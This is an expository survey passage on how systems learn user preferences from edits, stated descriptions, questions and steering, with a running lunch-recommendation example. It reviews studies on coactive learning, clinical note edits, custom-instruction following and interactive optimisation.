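A user who leaves a draft alone may be satisfied, or may think that another change isn't worth the effort. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2018) includes this possibility in its theory. An expert receives a plan, such as a delivery route, and improves it one small change at a time. The expert makes a change only if it adds at least κ units of utility, and stops when no single change adds that much. If κ is 0.5, the lunch user won't replace the noodle bar with the taqueria, which is only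 0.1 units better.

They count the expert's changes instead of measuring regret. For the standard update, the average number of changes per problem is at most 2R‖w*‖ / (κ√T). A second version multiplies each update by the number of changes the expert made, so plans that needed more work have more influence. With this version, the total number of changes can't exceed 4R²‖w*‖²/κ², however long the system runs, if the expert makes no mistakes and the features can represent the expert's preferences.

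In tests with simulated experts, weighting by effort usually worked best when the expert knew about a feature that the system couldn't see. It did badly in a few other tasks, probably because the first plans needed so many changes that the weights jumped too far and took a long time to settle. In one of these tasks, the method did much better when the expert was limited to between 5 and 15 changes per problem.

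However, fewer edits don't necessarily mean a good result. An expert who only swaps neighbouring stops may never discover that the whole route should be reversed. The system would then receive no corrections and keep producing similar routes. The bound would still hold, because it limits the expert's work rather than the utility lost in the final plan.

### Anchoring on the draft

Starting from a draft can also change what people write. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote some from scratch and edited a language model's drafts of others. The researchers compared the styles using a model trained to recognise texts by the same author.

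Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, not just towards human writing in general. But the edited texts remained much closer to the language model's style than to the person's unassisted writing, and were more like other people's edited texts than like anything the same person had written alone. The participants didn't seem to notice, or didn't mind. They rated their edited and unassisted texts as equally representative of their style, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft in future.

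A system learning from these edits would keep most of the model's style, since no one had changed it. If people didn't care about the remaining differences from their own style, the system would be right to ignore them too. If they just accepted phrasing they would never have chosen, the edits show only part of their preferences, as the weak user's did. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and it may exaggerate the gap because its record of each person's style came from only two unassisted texts, written for different tasks. Asking people to write from scratch now and then would reveal preferences that editing hides, but participants found that this took more effort.

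### Edits that contain new facts

The theory assumes that an edit improves the text according to a utility function the system could learn. Many edits instead add information that the system never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical appointments. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor might have added a test result that nobody mentioned during the appointment.

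Training on such edits teaches a model to invent things. Jeong and colleagues couldn't release the real notes, so they used GPT-5.5 to simulate edits to hospital summaries, taking the content from summaries that clinicians had written. Three small models trained on the raw edits included more of what clinicians wanted, but their accuracy scores on a five-point scale fell from 2.32 to 2.14, from 3.39 to 1.94, and from 2.92 to 1.95. Removing the unsupported edits before training kept most of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners checked ten cases and, in nine of them, judged the summaries produced after filtered training to be at least as well supported as the original model's.

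Personal preferences were harder to identify. Jeong and colleagues had the same software label each edit as a general improvement or a personal preference, such as bullet points. It agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on 16. Personal edits would have to be identified before a hospital could remove them to train one model for everyone, or before a system could keep them to learn one doctor's preferences.

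The lunch app has the same problem on a smaller scale. If someone swaps the curry house for the noodle bar because a friend is waiting there, the update rule would still lower the weight on spiciness, even though the choice had nothing to do with the food.

### Users who can't tell what would help

Some people know that a proposal is wrong without knowing what would be better. An exoskeleton wearer may feel unsteady but not know whether to ask for a wider step or less pelvic tilt. Tucker and colleagues chose the six settings in their follow-up partly because users could understand them fairly easily, so users would probably make worse suggestions for a device with more obscure settings.

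The theory allows for some bad suggestions. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that the same bound holds for expected regret even if the user's answers reach the share α only on average. A wearer who usually asks for a helpful change and sometimes asks for a harmful one can still teach the system. But if the wearer is guessing, the average improvement can fall to zero or below. Then no positive α describes the answers without an allowance for errors, and the guarantee is of little use.

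To guard against this, CoSpar lets wearers decline to make a suggestion and lets designers give suggestions less weight than comparisons. The lower weight makes sense because wearers have walked in both gaits they compare but have only imagined the one they suggest. After every trial, wearers also report whether the latest gait felt better than the one before, which they may be able to do even when they can't suggest a better gait.

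## Stating preferences in words

Users give reasons, corrections and edits in response to something the system has already shown them. They can also say what they want before the system shows them anything, and one sentence can apply to options that don't exist yet, such as restaurants that haven't opened.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions from descriptions. An instruction names the option to pick, such as "go to the noodle bar". A description gives information about the utility function, such as "spicy is bad". The instruction is enough to choose today's lunch, but it does not help when the noodle bar is shut. Knowing that spicy is bad helps with every menu, though it may not be enough to choose today's lunch.

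### How far ahead a message has to work

Which kind is more useful depends on the horizon, H. Here H is the number of decisions to which the message will apply, counting the current one. Sumers and colleagues value a message as follows:

value = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the expected utility of what the system picks now, after receiving the message. U_future is the average expected utility of its picks across the choices that might come up later. When H is 1, only the present choice counts, and its share shrinks as H grows.

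Suppose the lunch user mainly minds spiciness, with a weight of −4 on it and −1 on each of the other two features. Today they can go to the noodle bar (−1.7) or to a hotel restaurant (−2.7), which is just as mild but more expensive and farther away. Half of their later lunches will offer the same choice, and the other half will offer the taqueria (−4.0) or the bistro (−1.6). The app has no other information about the user, interprets messages literally, and picks at random when the message doesn't determine the choice.

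| Message | Today's lunch | Average later lunch | Value if H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the noodle bar" | −1.7 | −2.25 | −1.70 | −1.98 | −2.07 | −2.20 |
| "Spicy is bad" | −2.2 | −1.90 | −2.20 | −2.05 | −2.00 | −1.93 |

The instruction is worth 0.5 units more today, but the description is worth 0.35 units more at each later lunch. The description is therefore worth more in total once the message covers three lunches.

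An instruction also contains information about the user's tastes, which a literal listener ignores. Sumers and colleagues define a second kind of listener that infers which tastes would have made the message the most helpful thing to say. This listener needs some idea of the horizon the speaker had in mind. A user thinking only of today says "noodle bar" because it is cheaper and closer than the hotel. If the app took that as general advice, it might conclude that the user cares most about price and send them to the taqueria, which is the worst of the four for this user.

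### Mushroom guides and their tourists

To test the theory, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play mushroom guides, and kept the 99 who passed their checks. The researchers set the value of each colour and pattern. Each guide then advised 28 tourists, choosing every message from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Each tourist picked from the patch on the screen and then from zero, one or three further patches that the guide couldn't see. Of the 99 guides, 96 used both kinds of message. The guides favoured instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more.

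The researchers then gave each of the 2,772 messages to a simulated learner, which made 25 choices of its own, exploring in the same way as the exoskeleton algorithm CoSpar.

| How the learner used the message | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|
| No message | 12.14 |
| Took it literally | 10.23 |
| Inferred the guide's tastes and horizon together | 9.55 |
| Inferred the guide's tastes, knowing the horizon | 9.42 |

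One message cut regret by 16% when the learner took it literally and by 22% at best, so about 70% of the benefit came from its literal meaning. Learners that assumed the same horizon for every message did slightly worse than the one that inferred it, with regrets of 9.67 and 9.76. The extra gains from inference came mainly from instructions, whose literal meaning gives the least information about preferences.

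These conditions favour language. The guides were passing on values the researchers had assigned, so nobody had to work out what they liked, and the menus ruled out vague wording. The result measures how much a correct, unambiguous statement helps, which is probably close to the upper limit for one sentence of this kind.

The participants acting as guides departed from the theory in one respect, by regularly giving true values when exaggerating would have worked better. A guide who cared only about results would, for example, call spotted mushrooms worth 2 when they are worth 1, because the tourist would then pick them more reliably. If users of real systems are as honest as the participants, a system can infer more from their descriptions than this model did.

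### Describing films instead of naming them

People don't have a table of values to consult when they describe their tastes. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) asked 153 contractors to write a short paragraph about the films they like and another about the films they dislike. The contractors then used a search box to name five films they liked and five they disliked. Later they rated 40 films, some chosen to suit them and some picked at random.

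People took a median of 67 seconds to describe the films they liked and 174 seconds to name five. A version of Google's language model PaLM used the descriptions to rank films, while standard recommenders used the named films and other people's ratings. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when films a person rated highly come near the top of the list.

| What the recommender used | Films the person hadn't seen | Films picked at random |
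|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 0.511 ± 0.038 | 0.532 ± 0.034 |
| Overall popularity | 0.534 ± 0.036 | 0.624 ± 0.029 |
| Five liked films, best standard recommender in each column | 0.577 ± 0.037 | 0.644 ± 0.029 |
| Description, PaLM with three worked examples | 0.571 ± 0.038 | 0.650 ± 0.026 |
| Both, PaLM with three worked examples | 0.570 ± 0.037 | 0.640 ± 0.028 |

The description did about as well as the five films, but neither did much better than listing popular films, and the margins of error are wider than the differences. The same people supplied every score, so comparing scores within each person could detect smaller differences than these margins suggest. Even so, the table is stronger evidence that a minute of either kind of guidance adds little to popularity than that descriptions work as well as named films.

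The difference in time is also less clear than it looks, because everyone did the tasks in the same order. After naming their films, the contractors described their tastes again with the named films in front of them. The second description of what they liked took a median of 152 seconds, although it was slightly shorter and led to equally good recommendations. If Sanner and colleagues had timed only this second attempt, describing would have saved 22 seconds instead of 107. The first descriptions may have been quick because people wrote down whatever came to mind, which seems to have been enough for recommending films.

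Some descriptions revealed little about the writer's preferences. One contractor who liked fantasy films explained that they often involve magic and appeal to both children and adults, which defines the genre without saying which fantasy films the contractor prefers. A better model can't recover a preference that nobody wrote down, though it could learn more from the useful descriptions than PaLM did.

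Sanner and colleagues also report that adding dislikes made no meaningful difference. For descriptions, the scores and their margins are identical to three decimal places with and without dislikes on all four sets of films. Adding a paragraph to a model's input would normally change at least one of those digits, so this looks like a mistake in the table or the test. The result is not a good reason to conclude that saying "I hate horror" is useless.

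### Written profiles in AI assistants

PaLM is several generations old, and a film recommender only has to rank a list. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, tested written profiles in conversation. It brought back 530 people from 52 countries who, two years earlier, had stated how they wanted an AI to behave and rated replies from various models. Each person talked to four versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024, without knowing which was which.

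| Version | How often people preferred its first reply |
|---|---|
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Written profile of the user added to the prompt | 17.7% |
| Trained on everyone's earlier ratings | 28.5% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the user's own | 31.8% |

The model was less popular with a profile of the user than with no information about them, but learning from ratings made it more popular. Most of that gain came from pooling ratings across users, and adapting to the individual added only about three points.

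This result is weak evidence against stated preferences. The version with a profile gave the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the generic model, and people tended to choose longer replies. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profile's disadvantage in people's choices was no longer statistically significant.

Users didn't write their own profiles, either. Half the participants got a model given only their demographics, such as age and employment. The rest got a model given a summary that GPT-4o had written from their demographics, stated preferences and past conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the demographic version 52 and the summary version 59. The gaps that Kirk and colleagues report imply a rating of about 59 for the generic model too. They call the differences between the profile versions minimal, but seven points is more than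 the 5.8 by which individual training beat the generic model. Most likely, the demographic profiles lowered ratings and the summaries had roughly no effect.

The same study suggests that a general statement of preferences can stay accurate for years. When people saw what they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. It's easy to agree with your own words, but participants could also edit the text, and fewer than half did, mostly making small changes. Participants also considered stating preferences and rating replies the most acceptable ways for a system to learn about them, ahead of inferring their tastes from chat history or demographics.

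### Answering questions instead of writing

Someone who describes their preferences in writing has to guess which ones the system needs to know. A person who says they enjoy articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or may want to improve their serve, and may not notice the ambiguity. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 find such gaps by asking users questions, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE).

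The study compared three ways of asking users about their preferences. GPT-4 could invent an example for the user to judge, such as an article or an email address. It could also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user enjoys reading about health, or an open question, such as what the user's hobbies are. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic.

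The questions beat self-written descriptions in most settings, as the earlier comparison of learning curves showed. Yes-or-no questions were the most dependable and beat written descriptions on every topic, although the groups were too small to be confident of this for the ethics of stealing bread. Open questions were particularly good at finding out which articles people would read, and worked better than asking people to label real articles. For email addresses, only the invented examples did significantly better than knowing nothing about the user. This makes sense because few people have a view on plus signs in email addresses until they see one.

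Dou and Liu (2025) later tried to improve the questions in *TO-GATE* by training a model to plan a whole sequence of them and to summarise the answers for the task. They report a 9.32% improvement over baseline methods on standard tests, so results from a model that improvises its questions, as GPT-4 did, may understate what this approach can do.

### An hour of questions about the wrong things

Asking more questions doesn't help if the answers have no bearing on the later decisions. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had language models interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The interviewer asked ten questions about different areas of a person's psychology, then three to five more that depended on the answers. Participants then said what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

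| What GPT-5 knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. The sample was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points from the interview.

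Su and colleagues had another AI model examine 453 of the wrong predictions to find where the information was lost. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. GPT-5 had seldom overlooked or misread anything. In a separate check, a model that couldn't see the participants' choices examined 782 pairs of a person and a dilemma. It found an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. More often the transcript held a general remark relevant to the dilemma, but the option it seemed to favour matched the person's choice only 35% of the time, whereas the most common answer was right in 48% of the same cases.

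The interviews did contain information about personality. With the follow-up questions added, GPT-5 correctly identified people's self-reported Myers–Briggs personality type 54% of the time, up from 33%. But someone can describe their character at length without saying how they would act in a particular situation, such as when a friend asks them to lie.

This contradicts the GATE result less than it seems to. GPT-4 asked about articles to predict which articles people would read, while the hour-long interviews weren't about the dilemmas. But moral choices may be hard to predict from words even when the questions are on topic, since Li and colleagues had their least clear results with questions about the ethics of stealing bread.

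It is also unclear whether questions need to adapt to the answers. In the second group of 26 participants, Su and colleagues compared adaptive follow-ups with four fixed ones. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports a similar result for consumer choices. Researchers built a model of each participant from an adaptive AI interview (139 people) or a static one (154 people), and used it to predict the person's responses to real marketing material. The models from adaptive interviews did better than models based only on demographics, but no better than the models from static interviews. A lunch app might therefore do nearly as well with a short, well-chosen form as with a conversation.

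### What questions do to the person answering

Being asked questions by an assistant can change how carefully people check its replies. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as planning a trip or choosing a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two either-or questions. Each person received three replies, one that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. For example, if the lock had to be working within a week, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves, then recommend one that was suitable for self-installation but took two weeks to arrive.

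| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were also more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, although they didn't report trusting it more. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because their replies followed their answers, while everyone else's replies followed a preference the researchers picked at random from the possible ones. People with a better-fitting reply had fewer reasons to ask for changes of any kind. The difference in how often people named the fault (30% with questions and 38% without) could be due to chance.

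The comparison among people who had answered questions is more convincing, because every reply they received respected their answers. They accepted 60% of the replies with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. People seem to have assumed that the assistant had got the installation right once they had told it how they wanted the lock installed.

When a system asks users questions before making a suggestion, they accept it partly because they were asked, which matters for learning as well as for safety. A lunch app that asks questions and then treats acceptance as evidence of a good match would overestimate how well its suggestions match users' preferences.

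### Who starts the conversation

All these studies either told people to describe something or asked them a question, but an app can't count on users to begin on their own. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* first interviewed 12 users of Chinese social media apps. Nine said they wanted something different from their feed but couldn't say what. One would open the search bar and just stare at it.

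The researchers then gave 28 people a feed filled with two or three kinds of post. For 14 of them, the system started the conversation by commenting on the feed and offering options to click. The other 14 had a chat panel that displayed "How can I help you?" and had to start the conversation themselves. Both versions used the same language model.

| | User-started chat | System-started dialogue |
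|---|---|---|
| Effort (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 2.74 |
| Characters typed (median) | 73 | 0 |
| Used the tool within five minutes | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Time until a post from a neglected category | 247 s | 89 s |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 5.14 |

Of the seven people who hadn't opened the chat after five minutes, four said they didn't know what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon. A bigger icon would easily fix the second problem. The first is more fundamental, because a system that waits for guidance gets none from people who can't yet put their wishes into words. In the other group, most people typed nothing because clicking was enough. Some of those who came back for a third exchange started typing once they had a direction in mind.

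The experiment doesn't show that the benefit came from the system starting the conversation. The system-started version also had an observation about the feed and a set of clickable options, and the chat had neither. A chat panel with the same options under "How can I help you?" might have done just as well. The remark about the feed was certain to fit, because the researchers had made the feed repetitive. In a real app, the system would sometimes make such a remark about a feed that the user was enjoying.

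The sessions measured exploration more than learning. People in the system-started group looked at 7.4 categories of post on average, compared with 4.1 in the chat group, but nobody tested whether the system could predict their tastes better afterwards. A click on "Surprise me" is a clear request but gives the system very little information about what the person likes.

### Saying one thing and choosing another

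Even people who can put their preferences into words may later choose differently. One participant in Li and colleagues' study ruled out a kind of email address and later accepted one like it, which was probably an oversight. Other mismatches are more systematic. Sanner and colleagues cite evidence that people subscribe to podcasts they aspire to listen to, then listen to different ones. They designed their own study to keep people's descriptions and ratings as consistent as possible, so it probably shows how well descriptions work in the best case.

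It isn't obvious whether a system should follow users' stated preferences or their choices. If a lunch user asks for salads but keeps choosing burgers, a system that learns only from choices will treat the request as a mistake. But the user may have asked for salads because they want to stop choosing burgers. Most of these experiments measure how accurately a system predicts choices, so the request would be counted as an error in either case.

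### When the system ignores the statement

A description can be complete and correct and still have no effect. Many assistants let users save custom instructions, which are preferences that apply to every conversation. Most of these are descriptions in the sense used here, because they don't pick a particular answer. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) took 115 custom instructions from an existing dataset of Reddit posts and kept the 65 that concerned how to find or present information. An AI auditor, GPT-5 Mini, then posed as the user and looked for cases where GPT-5 Chat failed to follow each one.

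The auditor flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions. But when two people checked the flagged conversations, both saw a violation in only 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even experts often couldn't tell whether the model had done what the user asked.

The auditor caused some of the flags. One user had asked for Australian spelling, and the auditor told the model to copy out American spellings word for word. Another user had asked for short answers, and the auditor then requested three paragraphs. The model wrote three paragraphs, which is what most users would want. Because the auditor was searching for failures, the results can't be used to estimate how often instructions fail in ordinary use. GPT-5 Chat is also no longer a current model.

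The confirmed failures were common with elaborate instructions that switched between modes. For example, one instruction called for a brief reply to a question in brackets and a full reply to any other question, but the model sometimes gave full replies to bracketed questions too. Users who write rules like these have thought hardest about what they want, yet the model seems least likely to follow their instructions.

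*SEQUOR* (2026), a test built from simulated conversations with requirements taken from real ones, found that models follow instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on, even when there is only one instruction. The decline is much steeper when the user adds several requirements one after another. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports a similar decline with long histories, and a further one when users express their preferences less directly, for example with "I had a curry yesterday and regretted it" instead of "no spicy food".

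These failures particularly weaken the case for descriptions, because a description's benefit comes in later decisions. In the lunch example, "spicy is bad" overtook "go to the noodle bar" after two further lunches. Suppose the app acts on either message today but on only half of the later days, and picks at random on the rest. The description's advantage at each later lunch falls from 0.35 units to 0.175, and it needs three further lunches to catch up. If the app remembers only a quarter of the time, it needs six. A user who expects the app to forget that often may reasonably stop explaining their tastes and just name a restaurant each day.

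## Letting users steer a system that explores

A user who names a restaurant every day gets the lunch they want, but leaves the app nothing to explore. Steering is a compromise in which the user influences which options the system tries next, and the system still chooses among them and learns from the results. The user could suggest where to look ("try somewhere by the river"), pick which two restaurants the app should ask about, or criticise an example ("like this, but closer"). Some designers in the study by Chan and colleagues wanted this kind of influence over their optimiser, and the exoskeleton algorithm CoSpar provides it by accepting suggestions such as a longer step.

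Whether steering helps depends largely on what the user knows that the system doesn't, and the experiments differ a lot in this respect.

### Teaching a robot that explores

*Experiments in socially guided exploration* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) describes Leonardo, a robot that learns new tasks by combining its own exploration with help from a person. Leonardo has two internal drives. One tracks how unfamiliar recent events are, and the other tracks how reliably the robot can do the tasks it already knows. After a surprising event, the robot tries to learn how to reproduce it. If the robot is unsure of a known task, it practises, and if nothing new is happening, it tries something out.

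A person can suggest an action, point out an interesting result by naming it, or rearrange the objects. A suggestion makes Thomaz and Breazeal's robot, Leonardo, more likely to explore but doesn't guarantee it, so the robot may keep practising instead. In one session, a person's suggestions led to five of the six tasks the robot learned. The person also moved the toy box around, and the robot learned that opening the box didn't depend on the box's position. In a session of similar length on its own, the robot learned four tasks and no such general rule.

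In a larger comparison, Thomaz and Cakmak asked nine people to teach the robot Leonardo to turn a puzzle box's light blue, open its lid and make it play a song. Each result required the right sequence of actions. In other sessions, Leonardo explored the same box alone.

| | Alone | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before first reaching any of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Tasks learned in total | 10.4 | 7.6 |
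| Tasks about turning the light blue | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Tasks about opening the lid | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Starting positions, out of five, from which it could later open the lid | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Actions it later needed to turn the light blue | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The robot reached the goals sooner and learned them better with a teacher, but it learned a broader set of tasks alone, including some that no teacher had in mind. Thomaz and Cakmak suggest that this extra knowledge could be useful later, but they didn't test that.

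The comparison favours the teachers because most of the measures concern goals that the robot exploring alone could not have known about. The table shows only the six statistically significant differences of the 12 that the researchers tested. Chance would rarely produce six, but any single row could be due to chance. None of the teachers concentrated on the song, which was the hardest of the three goals.

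An experiment with a second robot showed more clearly what people contribute and what they miss. The robot was learning what happens when it pokes or grasps five simple objects. The researchers collected 756 examples by moving the objects in quarter-inch steps, and 14 people collected their own by placing the objects wherever they liked. One object was a box that opened only in one orientation and a few positions. People noticed this and tried many small variations around the positions that worked, so the robot learned more about rare effects from their examples than from the systematic ones. But 29% of the people never noticed that poking could tip some objects over, so their examples included no tipping.

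Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011) combined a teacher's demonstrations with a robot's own exploration so that the robot would learn a wide range of skills while depending less on its teacher.

These robots were all learning tasks rather than a person's preferences. Anyone can see whether a lid has opened, and Leonardo's teachers had seen how the box worked before they started. But someone who tells a lunch recommendation system to "try somewhere by the river" may never have eaten there, so they may not know whether they would like it.

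### Hints in a larger space

A hint should save more time when the robot has more possibilities to search. Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a small humanoid robot that had to sort magnetic objects into two cups. The teacher rewarded or punished each of the robot's first 20 actions, then only its mistakes and the five actions after each one. In half the sessions, the teacher could also click on an arm or part of the table before the robot acted. This cut the robot's choice from eleven actions to between two and five, among which it still had to find the right one.

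The researchers varied the number of situations the robot could distinguish by describing each object with either one measurement or four.

| Possible situations | Training time without hints | With hints | Situations visited without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 18 min | 14 min | 22 | 11 |
| 6,480 | 55 min | 31 min | 69 | 43 |

Hints cut training time by 4 minutes (22%) in the small version and 24 minutes (44%) in the large one. But they cut the number of situations visited by a larger share in the small version. Each figure is an average of only three sessions, all taught by a researcher who had practised. The direction of the result makes sense, but a beginner who clicked on the wrong part of the table would have sent the robot the wrong way.

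### Steering with false answers

If a system doesn't accept suggestions, users can still steer it by answering its questions strategically. Someone who disliked a film based on *The Hobbit* might click "like" anyway to get more fantasy films. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, where they test whether such answers help.

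They asked 21 people to help a Bayesian optimiser find the highest point of a curve that only the participants could see. In each round, the optimiser picked a position and prompted the participant for the curve's height there. The participant could give any answer. The screen also showed the optimiser's current estimate of the curve and the uncertainty in each part of it. The score was the true height of the best position picked so far, so a false answer couldn't raise it directly.

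Participants' scores were significantly higher, and rose faster, than those the same optimiser achieved with only true answers. Their answers were off by 19.7 on average, on a scale from 0 (the truth) to 100 (the largest possible distortion), and moderate distortion seemed to work best.

The lunch app shows why this works. Earlier, a cautious version of the app (κ = 1) chose the korma as the next dish after the user rated a mild noodle soup 7 and a very hot vindaloo 4. Suppose the user is sure they would love the medium-hot rogan josh, but can only rate dishes they have eaten. They could give the vindaloo a 6 instead of an honest 4.

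| Dish | Score after an honest 4 | Score after a false 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Noodle soup again | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Korma | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Rogan josh | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Jalfrezi | 5.1 | 6.8 |

The app assumes that similar dishes get similar ratings, so a higher rating for the vindaloo raises the app's estimate for the rogan josh. The app was already very uncertain about the rogan josh, and the small increase is enough to put it first. In Colella and colleagues' experiment, exaggerated answers also drew the optimiser away from a minor peak and towards parts of the curve it had not explored.

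But the false rating stays in the app's records. Even after the user gives the rogan josh an 8, the app predicts that they will give the hotter jalfrezi a 6.5, when with honest ratings it would have predicted a 4.9. The experiment didn't measure this kind of damage because each search ended once the optimiser reached its question limit. For a system that has to make many later choices, the damage could easily outweigh the time saved.

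Two of the 21 participants did worse than the optimiser did when it was given true answers. One reported not understanding the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see how the system would behave. The nine people who said they knew about Gaussian processes, the type of model the optimiser used, didn't score higher overall than the other 12. They seemed to improve faster, but the evidence for this was borderline.

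To steer this way, people need to know both where the best option is and how the system will react to a false answer. The participants could see both on the screen, and 18 of them had a background in computing, technology or engineering. In a small pilot that hid the optimiser's estimate, people were much less able to steer. Ordinary users can see neither the app's model nor a graph of their own tastes. If someone did know they would love the rogan josh, a button labelled "try this next" would serve them better, because they could get the same lunch without giving a false rating.

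### Choosing what to compare

Letting users pick which options to compare gives them an honest way to steer. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this with the ten experienced users mentioned earlier, who trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. The standard interface showed users two video clips of the robot, and they chose the better one. The new interface displayed all the clips in a circular chart, with similar movements grouped together. Users could pick any two groups, remove clips that didn't belong, and say which group was better.

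The system also suggested groups to compare. It trained three models of the user's preferences and looked for groups that the models ranked differently. The researchers asked users to follow these suggestions about two thirds of the time, and on average they did.

Users who look for comparisons themselves may find useful clips that are uncommon. Early in training, most clips show the robot falling over. If the user only ever says that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. A user browsing the clips might find one where the robot crawls forward a little, and say that this is better than lying still.

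| Result after 21 minutes of feedback | Two clips at a time | Groups, with choice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded | – | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

Nine of the ten users recorded more preferences with the new interface. It also produced a better policy (the rules the robot follows when it moves) in seven of the ten sessions.

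The 86.7% figure counts recorded preferences, and the software turns each group comparison into several of them. If a user prefers a group of five clips to a group of three, it records five pairs. Users therefore didn't make 86.7% more judgements, and one wrong judgement could make several recorded preferences wrong. The quality of the robot's movement is a better measure, but with ten users the difference in reward was not statistically significant. If the two interfaces were equally good, a result of at least seven out of ten in favour of the new one would still occur about 17% of the time.

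Steering also took more effort. Users rated the new interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use, and they had half an hour of training before they began. The person who trained the best robot called the new interface "more cognitively demanding".

### Separating choice from grouping

The new interface gave users an overview of the clips, let them judge groups, and let them choose what to compare. The experiment with people changed all three at once, so it can't show which one helped. The researchers separated choice from grouping in a simulation that compared three simulated users on six tasks. The first judged pairs that the system chose, the second judged groups that the system chose, and the third chose the groups itself.

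The reward scores below are on a common scale, on which the middle half of all results spans one unit.

| Simulated user | Preferences from 400 comparisons | Gain in reward over pairs, same number of comparisons | Reward, same number of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, chosen by the system | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Groups, chosen by the system | 1,209 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Groups, chosen by the user | 690 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

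Grouping tripled the number of preferences, but the system learned less from each one. When every method was limited to the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the system did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by the user did much better than those chosen by the system, a statistically clear difference. They also did better than ordinary pairs, although that difference could be due to chance.

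In the simulation, grouping increased the number of comparisons, and user choice improved their quality. With the same number of comparisons, however, the advantage of user choice over system choice (0.69 against 0.41) was not significant. The paper's headline improvement of 69.34% is the 0.69 in the table, which combines the effects of grouping and user choice.

Like the people who could see the whole curve, the simulated user had information that real users rarely have. It knew the true reward of every clip before choosing, and used this to spread its comparisons evenly from the worst movements to the best. A real user has to spend time watching the clips to find out which are good. The real users found only a third of their comparisons themselves, so their results depend less on choice than the simulation's do.

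### Criticising an example

Choosing between groups of clips requires an overview of the possibilities. Example critiquing requires much less of one. Someone looking for a flat can look at one and say what is wrong with it, and the system uses that criticism to decide what to show next. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) examines how a system can choose examples that prompt useful criticism.

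They illustrate the problem with a student who wants low rent. The student would also like somewhere unfurnished and within ten minutes of the university, but hasn't said so.

| Option | Rent (francs) | Minutes to university | Furnished | Chance of becoming a contender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 400 | 17 | Yes | Already best |
| Room | 500 | 32 | Yes | 13% |
| Apartment | 600 | 14 | No | 45% |
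| Studio | 600 | 5 | No | 49% |
| Apartment | 650 | 32 | No | 0% |
| Studio | 700 | 2 | Yes | 3% |
| Apartment | 800 | 7 | No | 0% |

The best choice for this student is the 600-franc studio, but a system that doesn't remember earlier criticisms may never show it. If the student complains that the first room is furnished, the system shows the most similar unfurnished place, which is the 600-franc apartment. When the student says this apartment is too far away, the system moves to the 800-franc one, and when the student says that one is too expensive, it goes back to the 600-franc apartment.

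A system that adds each criticism to a list of preferences avoids this loop. But it can still miss a preference if it shows only the options that best match the list. A student who sees only cheap furnished rooms may not realise that unfurnished places are available at a reasonable rent, and so may never mention that they would prefer one.

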